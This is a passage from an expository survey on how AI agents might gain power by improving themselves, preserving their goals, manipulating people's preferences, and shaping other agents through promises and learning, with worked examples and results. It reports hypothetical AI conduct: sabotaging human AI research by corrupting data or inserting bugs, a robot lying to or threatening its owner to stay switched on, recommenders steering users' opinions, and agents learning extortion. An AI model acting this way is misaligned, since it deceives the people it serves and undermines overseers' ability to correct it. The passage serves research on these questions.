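Whether an AI would hold back from improving itself also depends on its abilities at the time. Salib considers three: improving itself, seeing the risk in doing so, and aligning an improved system with its own goals. An AI won't hold back if it can't see the risk, and has no need to if it can align the improved system. Salib rates the danger to humans for each of the six orders in which these abilities could arrive. He then asks what the world would have to be like for each order to be likely, and rates the danger again.

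| Order of arrival | What the AI does | Danger at first sight | Danger if this order were likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improve, see risk, align | Improves, then pauses until it can align successors | Moderate | Moderate or high |
| Improve, align, see risk | Improves without a pause | High | Low |
| See risk, improve, align | Waits until it can align successors | Low | Low |
| See risk, align, improve | Waits until it can improve itself | Low | Low |
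| Align, see risk, improve | Improves as soon as it can | High | Low |
| Align, improve, see risk | Improves as soon as it can | High | Low |

Salib thinks the third row is by far the most likely, because easier abilities should arrive before harder ones. To see the risk, an AI has to understand that it has goals and that a better system might have different ones. To improve itself on purpose, it also has to be able to do advanced machine learning research. Alignment is harder still, because few capable systems share their maker's goals, and anyone looking for one that does will probably find many that don't first.

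He therefore predicts that AI progress will level off at roughly human ability, at least if the AI systems have any say in it. People would then have some time to solve alignment before AI systems did. He is fairly relaxed about being wrong. For instance, if alignment turned out to be easier than improving AI, people would probably solve it soon, since they can already improve AI.

His evidence for the order is that most people can follow the arguments about AI risk, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. GPT-4, a leading model when he wrote, could explain the risk arguments and apply them to AI systems building other AI systems, but did not seem very good at machine learning research. However, an AI that can explain the danger may not act on it, just as people who understand the danger are building more capable AI anyway.

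In *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively self-improving*, a question posted on LessWrong, KvmanThinking (2025) questions the common story in which self-improvement is what makes an AI powerful enough to kill everyone. An AI that alters its own parameters risks ending up with goals it would now reject. KvmanThinking suggests that it would need to be very good at introspection and philosophy to become more capable and keep its values, and that an AI that clever could already take over the world, so it would have no need to improve itself first.

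The comparison is plausible but hard to test, because nobody knows how much ability either task requires. An AI can work on alignment in private and discard its failures, while a failed attempt to seize power would alert everyone who might stop the next one. The argument also assumes that self-improvement happens through risky changes to the parameters. An AI could instead improve by getting faster processors or better information, which is as much of a problem for KvmanThinking's argument as for Salib's. Josh Snider, who answered the question, agreed that an AI could probably take over before it could build a more powerful AI that perfectly shared its values. He didn't find this reassuring, because he expects AI companies to have their systems work on improving AI regardless of what the systems would prefer.

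In another reply in the same discussion, the user faul_sname doubts that an AI able to do the research would consider the risk at all. Today's AI agents will rearrange operations and write tests if asked to speed up code for graphics chips. They are very unlikely to wonder whether the code will help train a future competitor, let alone to sabotage that competitor. Salib excludes from his argument systems that have no model of their own goals, because they don't improve themselves in his sense, but he calls their use in AI research a serious danger.

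### The timing problem

Salib's last step assumes that an agent has reason to care what it will want later. In the usual argument for this, as *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) puts it, an AI considering whether to replace its paperclip goal still has that goal, so it will choose whichever goal leads to the most paperclips, probably the old one. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* makes the stronger claim that an agent that cares only about maximizing its utility function will never choose an action it can foresee would alter that function.

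Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, choosing one's ends for good reasons. Arguments about convergent goals rely only on means-rationality, since they are supposed to apply whatever an agent wants. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal doesn't thereby fail to take a means required by any goal it has.

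If the chess robot installs an upgrade on Monday that will make it want only to play checkers from Tuesday on, it still wants to win at chess on Monday and plays that day's games as well as it can. It plays no chess on Tuesday, but by then it no longer wants to. It never seems to neglect a goal that it has at the time.

A well-known view of practical rationality makes it less strange that an improved agent might give up a goal. On this "wide-scope" view, which Way defends in *Defending the Wide-Scope Approach to Instrumental Reason*, rationality requires people either to intend the necessary means to an end or not to intend the end. Someone who plans to catch an early train but won't set an alarm can become consistent by setting the alarm or by giving up on the train.

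The natural objection is that the robot makes its mistake on Monday, when it decides to install the upgrade. It still wants to win at chess, including on Tuesday, and it knows the upgrade will prevent that. Keeping the goal is a means to achieving it. Southan and colleagues reply that means-rationality allows an agent to set itself up to fail at a goal if it will no longer have that goal when it fails.

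This reply works only for some kinds of goal. The disagreement is clearer in terms of utility. Let *u*<sub>0</sub> be the agent's utility function now, *u*<sub>*t*</sub> the one it will have at time *t*, and *s*<sub>*t*</sub> the state of the world at that time. An agent could judge a plan in either of two ways:

By its present goals: Σ *u*<sub>0</sub>(*s*<sub>*t*</sub>)

By its goals at each time: Σ *u*<sub>*t*</sub>(*s*<sub>*t*</sub>)

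An agent that judges plans by its present goals has a reason to refuse an upgrade that would make it stop pursuing them. An agent that judges plans by the goals it will have at each time lacks that reason, and might even prefer to want something very easy to get. In a related result, Everitt, Filan, Daswani and Hutter found in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) that agents can modify themselves harmlessly if they foresee the effects and judge the future by their current utility function, but not if they are hedonistic and care about whatever utility they will register later.

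Expected-utility maximizers, as researchers normally define them, judge plans by their present goals, so the timing problem is no reason for them to be careless about keeping those goals. They may still sometimes change a goal on purpose, for example to win another agent's cooperation, but only because the change serves the goal they have now. The paper is more persuasive as a warning that an agent can have a goal, in the ordinary sense, without caring what happens after it loses that goal. Predicting that AI systems will protect their goals requires knowing something about how they value the future.

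If the timing problem holds, an AI could either turn itself into something with different goals or refrain, without being irrational. Salib could then no longer conclude from rationality alone that it would refrain. Southan and colleagues argue about what rationality requires and do not predict that AI systems will drop their goals, so Gallow's probabilistic finding that agents with random desires lean towards keeping them could still hold.

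The timing problem also barely weakens Salib's argument when the successor is a separate system. While the steel AI is taking apart its maker's hardware, the maker still has the goal of making paperclips and is failing to achieve it. Because that goal never changed, building the steel AI is still a mistake by the maker's own standards.

### Agents that do not mind, and what selection does with them

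Some agents might not protect their goals even if most would. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives a mathematical method for turning any goal that meets its definition of "basic" into one that an AI would let its developers change.

An agent that improves itself may also change its goals by accident. When KvmanThinking argued that almost any utility function leads an agent to preserve its values, Zac Hatfield-Dodds asked why anyone should be so confident that systems capable of improving themselves will have a utility function of that sort. Charlie Steiner thought repeated self-modification should end in agents that preserve their goals, but could start with something fairly incoherent, "like a LLM [large language model] or a human". Steiner withdrew one technical argument for this view during the discussion, but maintained that Hatfield-Dodds's question still stood.

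A more capable successor may be built even if only one agent is willing to build it. Faul_sname imagined 100 AI agents, 99 of which refrain from building a more capable successor because they expect it not to advance their goals. The hundredth builds one, either because it doesn't care whether the successor shares its goals or because it wrongly believes that it will. KvmanThinking objected that any AI with goals would care whether its successor pursued them. But an agent that cares would still build the successor if it were overconfident that their goals would match.

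The chance that at least one agent goes ahead rises steeply with the number of agents. If each of 100 agents independently has a 99% chance of refraining, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%. With three agents, it is about 3%. Agents built from the same model would probably decide alike, which makes it more likely that all of them refrain, but also that all of them go ahead.

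Salib argues that AI systems could resist an arms race better than people can. They might be able to show each other their code, or predict an exact copy's plans from their own, and only a few systems would be able to improve themselves at first. He suggests that they might even stop people from building better AI by corrupting data, adding bugs to code or producing false results.

Such cooperation would help agents that want to refrain but fear that others won't. It would help less against an agent that doesn't want to refrain, because the others would have to find and stop it. Salib concedes that people might keep making capable AI systems until there were too many to coordinate. Sabotaging human research would also be hard for systems that depend on humans for their hardware. Developers choose which systems to keep and what work to assign, so they could favour systems that cooperate with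 them. Snider points out that earlier versions of Claude and ChatGPT already helped create the current ones, and researchers have begun to measure how much of this work AI systems do.

Selection of this kind can make self-improvement common without making it good for the agents that do it. If the hundredth agent was overconfident, its successor works against it, and the other 99 must also contend with that successor although they avoided the mistake.

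### Self-improvement that depends on influence

According to Salib, an agent can safely improve itself only if it can give its successor its own goals. When the successor is a separate system, passing on its goals means influencing another agent's preferences, so the two routes overlap. An agent that can't do this must either limit itself to upgrades that don't change its goals or accept the risk that its successor will have different ones.

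An agent that is good at aligning a successor isn't necessarily good at influencing others. When it builds a successor, it can choose the training data, examine the parameters and discard versions that turn out badly. Its main disadvantage is that the successor will be more capable than it is and may hide its goals. A robot that hopes to interest its owner in chess may be smarter than he is, but he already has his own goals, and the robot can't start over with a new copy of him if its first attempt fails.

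## Changing what other agents want

The chess robot has several ways to get its owner to leave it plugged in. It could truthfully tell him that it uses very little electricity, or lie about how much it uses. It could offer him its prize money or threaten to delete his files. It could also get him to enjoy watching it play. Any of these might keep the robot running, but only the last would make the owner want something new.

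Applying the expected-utility formula to the owner instead of the robot shows the difference. Facts and lies change how likely he thinks each outcome is. Payments and threats change what will happen if he unplugs the robot, since he would then lose the prize money or the files. Only preference influence changes his utility function, which is how desirable he finds the outcomes themselves.

Information can change the owner's decision only if it bears on something he already wants. Suppose he thinks a night's electricity costs him 10 units of utility, and he doesn't care about chess. Leaving the robot on is worth −10 to him and unplugging it is worth 0, so he unplugs it. Learning that the true cost is only 1 doesn't change his mind, because −1 is still less than 0, but a payment worth 2 on top of that would. If he came to value the night's games at 12, he would leave the robot on even if he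 still believed the cost was 10, since 12 − 10 = 2.

The effects also end in different ways. An owner who believed a lie goes back to unplugging the robot when he learns the truth, and one who took money may do the same when it runs out. An owner who enjoys the games has no such reason to unplug it, though he may lose interest in them.

### Four hard cases

Many preferences depend on beliefs. A voter who wants less unemployment may prefer a party because she thinks its policies will create jobs. Her preference for less unemployment is final, or close to it, while her preference for the party is derived from it and from her belief about the policies. If that belief changes, her derived preference can change while her final one stays the same. Strictly speaking, influencing preferences means changing final ones, but it can be hard to tell when that has happened.

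**New facts that change a vote.** If the voter reads accurate employment figures and switches parties, she has new information and the same final preferences. If someone gave her false figures, they deceived her without changing what she ultimately wants. True statements can also mislead. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of keeping someone off a plane by telling them about real, recent crashes. The traveller probably ends up overestimating the danger, which is a belief. But if the traveller then looked up the accident statistics, accepted them and still hated the idea of flying, that would look more like a new preference.

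**An advertisement that creates a taste.** An advertisement that gives the price of a soft drink provides information. One that shows the drink beside attractive people at parties, until viewers want it for its own sake, changes a preference, since the viewers know that the drink won't get them invited to parties. An advertisement that gets people to try the drink is harder to classify. They may have discovered a drink they would always have liked, or drinking it repeatedly may have made them like it, and the sales figures would look the same in either case.

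**A drug that changes a desire.** A drug that stops a smoker from craving cigarettes is the clearest of the four cases, because it changes what he wants without giving him any evidence or argument. If he took it because he wanted to be healthy, it removed a desire that conflicted with one he kept. If someone had slipped it into his coffee, it would have changed his desires in the same way, so both count as preference influence, even if we judge them differently. A drug that makes a person feel full is a less certain case, because someone who likes to eat when hungry and stop when full may have kept that preference throughout.

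Suppose people in a town stop wearing suits to work over several years. A man who wore one only to fit in still wants to dress like his colleagues; he has just noticed that they dress differently now. But younger people who grow up finding suits ugly do have different preferences. If a clothing company encouraged the change, measuring its influence would mean comparing what these younger people want now with what they would have wanted without the company, which nobody can observe.

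It helps to ask whether a person would still want something after correcting every false belief about it. The answer is rarely clear, because an argument, a film or a friendship usually changes both what people know and what they care about.

### Drawing an incentive

Whether an agent has a reason to change someone's preferences depends on what those preferences affect. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) studies this with causal influence diagrams. In these diagrams, a decision node stands for the agent's choice, a utility node for something the agent tries to maximize, and a structure node for anything else that matters. An arrow from one node to another shows that the first directly affects the second. If an arrow points to the decision node, the agent can observe what the arrow comes from before choosing. The arrows never form a loop.

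One of their examples is an algorithm that recommends posts to a user and tries to get as many clicks as possible. Its diagram has these arrows:

- original opinions → the algorithm's model of those opinions → choice of posts
- original opinions → influenced opinions
- choice of posts → influenced opinions
- choice of posts → clicks
- influenced opinions → clicks

The influenced opinions are the ones the user holds after seeing the posts. The designers want the algorithm to show posts that match the user's interests. They don't want it to show polarising posts to make the user's clicks more predictable.

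An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable if its effect on that variable makes a difference to its utility. Everitt and colleagues define this with a hypothetical question. Suppose the agent's decision stayed the same in every other respect, but the variable *X* took the value it would have had under some other decision *d*. There is an incentive on *X* if, whichever optimal policy the agent follows, this would change its expected utility:

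E[U<sub>*X*(*d*)</sub> | what the agent observes] ≠ E[U | what the agent observes]

Some made-up numbers show how this works. Suppose political posts make a user angry, while other posts leave the user calm, and that out of 100 posts the user clicks on this many:

| | Calm user | Angry user |
|---|---|---|
| Political posts | 30 | 70 |
| Other posts | 40 | 20 |

Political posts make the user angry and get 70 clicks. Other posts leave the user calm and get 40, so the algorithm gets the most clicks by showing political posts. If it showed political posts but the user had the opinions they would have formed after seeing the other posts, the user would be calm and click on only 30. So 40 of the 70 clicks come from the algorithm's effect on the user's opinions, which means the algorithm has an instrumental control incentive on those opinions.

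We can often spot such incentives without any numbers. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on a variable if and only if a path of arrows runs from the decision through that variable to a utility node. In the example, only the clicks and the influenced opinions lie on such a path. The algorithm would also benefit from choosing the user's original opinions, but it cannot affect them. A path shows only that an incentive is possible. If angry and calm users clicked on the same posts, the path would still be there, but the algorithm would gain nothing by making anyone angry.

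To remove the incentive, Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the algorithm for predicted clicks instead of real ones. A separately trained model predicts them from the user's original opinions, so the algorithm can't raise its score by changing those opinions. In the example, political posts now score 30 and other posts 40, so the algorithm stops showing politics. It is still rewarded for predicted clicks, so it should still choose posts that the user likes. However, the predictions have to be about the original user. If the model learned from people whose opinions earlier posts had already changed, its predictions could reward the algorithm for the influence the designers wanted to avoid. One way to prevent this is to train the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the user saw it on its own.

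### Influence without an incentive

Even then, the algorithm may keep changing opinions by accident. Suppose a calm user would click on 45 political posts instead of 30. The redesigned algorithm would choose politics because it suited the original user, and the user would still end up angry.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, generalize the redesign and discuss this problem. They call a part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to specify what we want for it and easy for an agent to do harm by deliberately influencing it. A person's political beliefs might be an example. Their agents evaluate each action as if the delicate part would develop as it would under some default action, so they have no reason to steer it, though they may still affect it while pursuing something else.

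The method is therefore safe only if the delicate part is also *stable*, meaning that accidental effects are unlikely to be bad. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to a puzzle box that opens when someone presses the right spots but stays shut even when used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be relatively stable, since most people can think critically when many influences pull them in different directions. The imaginary user who gets angry after a run of political posts is not stable. A single example like that can show that something is unstable, but how to prove stability remains an open question.

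The path criterion applies equally well to self-improvement. In a diagram of the chess robot, one path could run from its decision through the quality of its search algorithm to its wins, and another through the owner's preferences and the hours he leaves it switched on. The robot could have an incentive along both paths, but the diagram wouldn't show which was stronger. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their results hold even when nobody knows the quantities involved, so they can't be used to compare the strength of two incentives.

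### When influence is manipulation

Openly teaching a friend to love opera can change their preferences without manipulating them. Manipulation can also leave a person's preferences unchanged, as the story about the plane crashes shows. In a review of existing definitions of manipulation, Carroll and colleagues found that the definitions depend on incentive, intent, covertness and harm, but differ in which of the four they require.

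An AI system has an **incentive** to do something if doing it increases the system's reward in training. Systems can manipulate people without such an incentive. A system with random settings could conceivably do it by chance, and a language model can learn to manipulate people by imitating its training text.

A system with an incentive to influence people's preferences will not necessarily act on it. The system may have had too little data or training to discover that influence would help it, or may not be capable of influencing people. Training can also settle on a strategy that is better than all similar ones but not the best overall. And if people are hard to influence, the benefit may not be worth the effort.

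A system that gets the highest possible reward might not manipulate anyone. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, imagine a recommender that gets a utility of 1 if the user watches something and 0 otherwise. The user prefers either comedy or drama, the recommender knows which, and the user will watch anything that is addictive or fits that preference. The recommender can therefore get 1 every time either by showing addictive content or by giving users what they like. Both policies are optimal, so we can't predict from its reward which one it will follow.

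**Intent.** Carroll and colleagues say a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as planning or reasoning about how that behaviour affects some objective. This would separate systems that reliably act on an incentive to manipulate from those that do so by chance, but researchers don't agree on how to measure intent. Ward and colleagues propose that an agent intends an outcome if another action would be just as good for the agent, were that action guaranteed to produce the same outcome. They test this by causing the outcome and checking whether the system changes its behaviour. When they instructed GPT-4 to make a user say "banana", it stopped hinting if the user mentioned bananas first, but kept hinting if the user mentioned apples.

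The test can give the wrong result. GPT-4 agreed to translate instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Ward and colleagues point out that a naive reading of this implies GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. It seems more likely that the extra sentence made the request look dangerous.

**Covertness.** Influence is covert to the extent that a person doesn't realize how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires this. If a person knows about the influence, they call it persuasion when the person accepts it and coercion when the person doesn't. They don't settle how much a person has to know. For instance, a user may know that an algorithm chooses the posts but not what it is designed to maximize. Secrecy is also risky for an agent, since an owner who discovers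 what his robot has been doing to him may shut it down.

**Harm.** A common view is that an action harms people if they would have been better off without it. To apply this to preferences, we need to know how they would have changed anyway and which changes are for the better. Many more people register as organ donors when they have to opt out instead of opting in, mostly because changing a default takes effort. This may be a beneficial manipulation, but one could argue that it harms people by bypassing their judgement. Some researchers avoid the question by treating all intentional influence as manipulation. This definition would include a maths tutor teaching pupils who asked for its help. Carroll and colleagues think the definition goes too far.

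### Fanatics and yes-men

An agent that can change people's preferences also has to decide which preferences to give them. In the post *Optimisation in manipulating humans*, Armstrong, who devised the box-pushing model, describes two possibilities for an AI whose task is to satisfy human preferences. Such an AI would want to give people preferences that it can easily satisfy, and might use drugs, brain surgery or extreme propaganda to do so. It could turn a person into an "engineered fanatic" with one particular set of values, or into a yes-man who agrees to anything it suggests.

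Armstrong wanted a way to detect manipulation. He supposes that an AI can be rewarded for maximizing any of many utility functions, but only if the human agrees to that function. The AI will then want the human to agree to whichever function it can most easily score highly on. Rescaling the functions can change which one that is, though it would make no difference to an AI that couldn't influence anyone. Armstrong hoped to use this sensitivity to rescaling as a warning sign, because if an AI is honestly learning what people want, the values they end up with shouldn't depend much on the details of its reward. But an AI might turn people into yes-men under many different versions of the reward, in which case the warning sign would not appear.

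A yes-man suits many different goals, so he might be the better choice for an agent whose plans could change. Armstrong doesn't pursue this, but we can try it with the chess robot. Suppose the robot plans to win more games by getting faster processors. A fanatic about buying processors would add 40 wins a month, while a yes-man would add only 30 because he waits for the robot's requests. If the robot then discovers that it needs chess books instead, the fanatic adds nothing and the yes-man still adds 30. The fanatic therefore adds more wins on average only if the chance that the plan lasts is above 75%. If he would also interfere with a new plan and reduce the robot's wins by 20 a month, that chance has to be above about 83%.

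This comparison depends on the owner caring only about buying processors. If he wanted the robot to win at chess for its own sake, he would be just as willing to buy books once he learned that they helped more. He would adapt to a change of plan almost as well as a yes-man, and he wouldn't need to wait for instructions.

An owner who shares the robot's final goal would stop helping only if that goal changed, and a robot that judges the future by its present goals might prefer that. If an upgrade made the robot want to play checkers, a yes-man would help it do so, while an owner devoted to chess might reinstall the old version. An agent that wants to protect its final goal is therefore often better off with a person who shares it, though a yes-man is best if the agent wants help with whatever it comes to want.

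A yes-man also has to defer to the robot in particular, because one who agreed with everybody would unplug it if a neighbour suggested doing so.

### When the judge changes too

The chess robot can count its wins to tell whether changing its owner was worthwhile. An AI whose goal is to satisfy its owner has no such independent measure, because changing what he wants also changes what counts as satisfying him. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask whether such a system should serve the preferences the person had before the change or those they have afterwards.

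Their model builds on the Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent takes a series of actions, each of which affects the state of the world and earns a reward. They add the person's cognitive state, θ, and give each θ its own reward function, R<sub>θ</sub>. An action can change θ as well as the world, so a person may evaluate the same action differently before and after it changes them.

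A cognitive state includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences, so the model covers more than influence over preferences. Carroll and colleagues agree that it would be strange to say that people's reward functions had changed when only their beliefs had. But they doubt that current methods of learning what people want can reliably distinguish the two kinds of change.

In one of their examples, an AI system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories or do nothing. Exposure makes him a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. Bob's rewards for each step are:

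| | As judged by natural Bob | As judged by influenced Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | −100 |
| Expose Bob | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system tries to maximize the sum of Bob's rewards, where Bob judges each step by his preferences at the time. Over *H* steps, doing nothing earns 10*H*. Exposing him at every step earns −100 at the first step and 100 at each later one, for a total of 100*H* − 200. Doing nothing earns more over two steps (20 versus 0), but exposure earns more over three (100 versus 30), even though natural Bob would have objected to every exposure.

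Carroll and colleagues argue that, even if the numbers are right, concluding that turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist is best for him requires two assumptions. We must be able to add up a person's welfare over time, and to compare the satisfaction of his earlier and later selves. Philosophers and economists, they say, dispute both.

Influence of this kind, like an upgrade that takes a lot of resources, is worthwhile only if the agent has enough time to benefit from it. Carroll and colleagues prove a version of this for simple cases in which the person can change only once and can't change back. If the system can earn a higher average reward from the changed person than from the original one, influencing the person becomes optimal once the system plans far enough ahead. However, planning ahead can also make influence less worthwhile. Clickbait gets an immediate click but reduces the user's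 trust later, so a system that plans only one step ahead is the most likely to use it.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards for judging what a system does by applying them to Bob and to Derek, who is based on an example by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he isn't pursuing it. His AI assistant could motivate him to, but he would hate being a poet. The table shows what a system would do under each standard if it had at least three steps.

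| Whose judgement counts | Bob, at first in his natural state | Derek, at first ambitious |
|---|---|---|
| The person at each step | Expose him | Leave him alone |
| The person at the end | Expose him | Encourage him until the last step |
| The person at the start | Leave him alone | Encourage him |
| The person as he would have been at each step without the system | Leave him alone | Encourage him |
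| The person at each step, but the system may not influence him | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
| The person now, ignoring all later steps | Leave him alone | Encourage him |
| One version of the person, chosen by the designers | Depends on the version | Depends on the version |
| Every version of the person, none of whom may find the result worse than if the system did nothing | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |

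Relying on the person's original judgement pushes Derek into a life he hates, even though it looks safe. It can also trap people in their present views. If Bob had been a conspiracy theorist at the start, the system would keep showing him conspiracy theories so that he stayed one.

Under two of the standards, a system would leave both men alone whatever its designers prefer, but these standards are so cautious that they often rule out any action. That would be a poor result for a tutor or a therapy chatbot, which people use because they want to change.

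Carroll and colleagues argue that existing systems come closest to some of the riskier standards. Recommenders that maximize clicks over time resemble the first, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. The usual way of training language models on human ratings resembles the second, because people rate a response after reading it, when it may already have influenced them. Both comparisons simplify how these systems work.

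Another example suggests that no general standard will work. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch when an AI personal trainer could nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge while she is tired, but once she has some energy, she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Carroll and colleagues give her exactly the same rewards as Bob. Someone might well think that the trainer should nudge Diana and that the other system should leave Bob alone, but no rule based only on the model's structure could recommend both. Carroll and colleagues accept that the model omits things that might explain the difference, but they think it would be very hard to identify everything relevant and get people to report it accurately.

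## Winning others' help without changing what they want

Besides improving itself or changing what others want, an agent can change what others have reason to do while their preferences stay the same. For example, a large enough payment will persuade the chess robot's owner to leave the robot plugged in, even if he doesn't like chess.

### Promises that cost little or nothing

*K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2011) studies an outsider who wants the players of a game to act in a certain way. The outsider can only promise the players money that depends on what they all do, and can't change the rules, forbid moves or fine anyone. One strategy dominates another if it does at least as well whatever the other players do, and better in at least one case. The paper assumes only that players avoid dominated strategies, so nobody has to guess what anyone else will do.

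In their opening example, two agents each choose between a fast and a slow machine, and a machine works at half speed if both choose it. The first agent's payoff comes first:

| | Second agent picks fast | Second agent picks slow |
|---|---|---|
| First agent picks fast | 3, 3 | 6, 4 |
| First agent picks slow | 4, 6 | 2, 2 |

The outsider wants them to use different machines. It promises the first agent 10 if both pick the fast machine, and the second agent 10 if both pick the slow one. The fast machine is now better for the first agent, and the slow one for the second, whatever the other agent does. They therefore choose different machines, and the outsider pays nothing.

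Other outcomes do cost money. If *z* is the outcome the outsider wants, *z*<sub>*i*</sub> is player *i*'s part in it and *z*<sub>−*i*</sub> is everyone else's, the lowest possible cost is

*k*(*z*) = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> max over *x*<sub>*i*</sub> of [*U*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>, *z*<sub>−*i*</sub>) − *U*<sub>*i*</sub>(*z*<sub>*i*</sub>, *z*<sub>−*i*</sub>)]

For each player, we take the most that player could gain by deviating alone, and then add up these gains. The prisoner's dilemma is a simple test:

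| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First player defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 instead of 3. The outsider can remove this incentive by promising each player 2 for cooperating, whatever the other does. Cooperating then yields 5 against a cooperator, the same as defecting, and 2 against a defector, where defecting yields 1. Cooperation therefore weakly dominates defection, and the outsider pays 4 in total. Offering either player less would leave that player a reason to defect when the other cooperates.

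Mutual defection costs the outsider nothing, because neither player can gain by being the only one to switch. Monderer and Tennenholtz prove more generally that the outsider can secure an outcome without paying anything if and only if it is already a Nash equilibrium. The promise insures each player against the others failing to do their part, and the outsider never has to pay because they all do it.

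If the outsider would be happy with any of several outcomes, finding the cheapest promise is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly.

### What the promises depend on

The promise of 10 in the machine example works only because the agents believe it. The same promise from an outsider known to have 50 cents would not influence them, even though nobody would ever collect the money. Monderer and Tennenholtz assume that the outsider is reliable and call this reliability its only source of power.

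They also assume that the outsider can see what the players do. Seeing their actions may not be enough if the players know something that the outsider doesn't. In one example, a player knows which of two situations has arisen, and the outsider wants a different action in each. The outsider would have to promise at least 7 more for the first action than for the second to get the first action in the first situation, and at least 1 more for the second than for the first to get the second action in the second situation. No pair of payments does both, however much the outsider can pay. But Monderer and Tennenholtz describe a class of auctions in which an outsider can secure an equilibrium for free without knowing what the bidders think the goods are worth.

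They leave three other difficulties for later work: players may collude, systems may fail, and a second outsider may want something else. In the machine example, the agents would have a reason to collude. If both picked the fast machine, they would get 3 + 3 + 10 = 16 in total, instead of the 10 they get by doing as the outsider wishes, and could split the extra 6. Smaller promises would avoid this. With 2 for the first agent and 5 for the second, each agent's preferred machine is still dominant, but sharing a machine would earn them at most 9 in total. An outsider should therefore promise no more than necessary, which also limits the payment if an agent picks the wrong machine by accident.

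### Steering how another agent learns

An agent without money or a reputation can still reward and punish another agent through its own moves. If the other agent learns from experience, it may learn to do what the first agent wants without ever believing a promise. AI researchers call this *opponent shaping*.

Learning agents that play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly tend to end up defecting, because each adjusts its strategy as if the other's were fixed. Foerster and colleagues changed this in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), or LOLA. Let θ<sup>1</sup> and θ<sup>2</sup> be the numbers that determine each agent's strategy, and *V*<sup>1</sup> the first agent's expected return. The two kinds of learner try to increase different things:

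Ordinary learner: *V*<sup>1</sup>(θ<sup>1</sup>, θ<sup>2</sup>)

LOLA learner: *V*<sup>1</sup>(θ<sup>1</sup>, θ<sup>2</sup> + Δθ<sup>2</sup>)

Here Δθ<sup>2</sup> is the step the second agent is about to take to improve its own return. That step depends on how the first agent plays, so a LOLA learner favours strategies that teach the second agent to cooperate. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) notes that LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat, usually copying the other agent's previous move.

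LOLA needs to know or estimate the other agent's parameters, looks only one step ahead, and assumes that the other agent is an ordinary learner. When two LOLA agents meet, each expects to steer the other without adapting to being steered, which *COLA* (2022) calls "arrogant" behaviour. A successor called M-FOS (2022) needs no model of the opponent. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), its agents discovered a form of extortion, in which the victim does best by cooperating but the extorter takes most of the benefit. The theorists William Press and Freeman Dyson had described this kind of strategy in 2012. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) describes a system that works out its own learning rule by playing against others. Once in use, it doesn't need to know their strategies or parameters.

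More recent experiments use large language models. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained pairs of copies of a small model, Gemma 2 2B. One copy, the learner, updated itself after every 20 rounds. The other, the shaper, updated itself only after five such episodes, and saw a running count of how often each outcome had occurred. It could therefore learn how its play affected the learner's later behaviour. The average payoffs per round were:

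| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Its opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper cooperated often at first, then less, and finally hardly at all, while its opponent kept cooperating. The opponent could have got a payoff of at least 1 per round by always defecting. In the stag hunt, where both players do best by hunting the stag together but either can play safe by hunting a hare, the shaper had nothing to gain from exploitation and both players benefited. Shaping still worked when the opponent was much more cooperative or much less cooperative at the start. The agents chose between two fixed words and could not talk to each other, so the experiment provides little evidence about more complex interactions.

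Shaping can also produce a fairer result. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, found that language models trained separately to maximize their own rewards became greedy in all three of the games they tested. They then used a method called Advantage Alignment. An action's advantage, *A*, is how much better it is than the agent's average from that position. Instead of reinforcing an action at time *t* in proportion to its own advantage *A*<sup>1</sup><sub>*t*</sub>, the first agent uses

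*A*<sup>1</sup><sub>*t*</sub> + βγ *A*<sup>2</sup><sub>*t*</sub> Σ<sub>*k*<*t*</sub> γ<sup>*t*−*k*</sup> *A*<sup>1</sup><sub>*k*</sub>

where *A*<sup>2</sup> is the other agent's advantage, γ makes older results count for less and β sets the strength of the effect. If the first agent has done well lately, the sum is positive and the agent learns to help the other. If it has done badly, the sum is negative and it learns to hurt the other.

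One of the games tested this with conversation. Each player privately draws rock, paper or scissors, and the winning hand makes coins worth 10 to its holder and 1 to the other player. The players exchange messages and then say how many coins they want. They earn most together by telling the truth and giving all the coins to the player who values them more. Average rewards per round were:

| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
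|---|---|---|
| Greedy with greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperative with greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Reciprocal with greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
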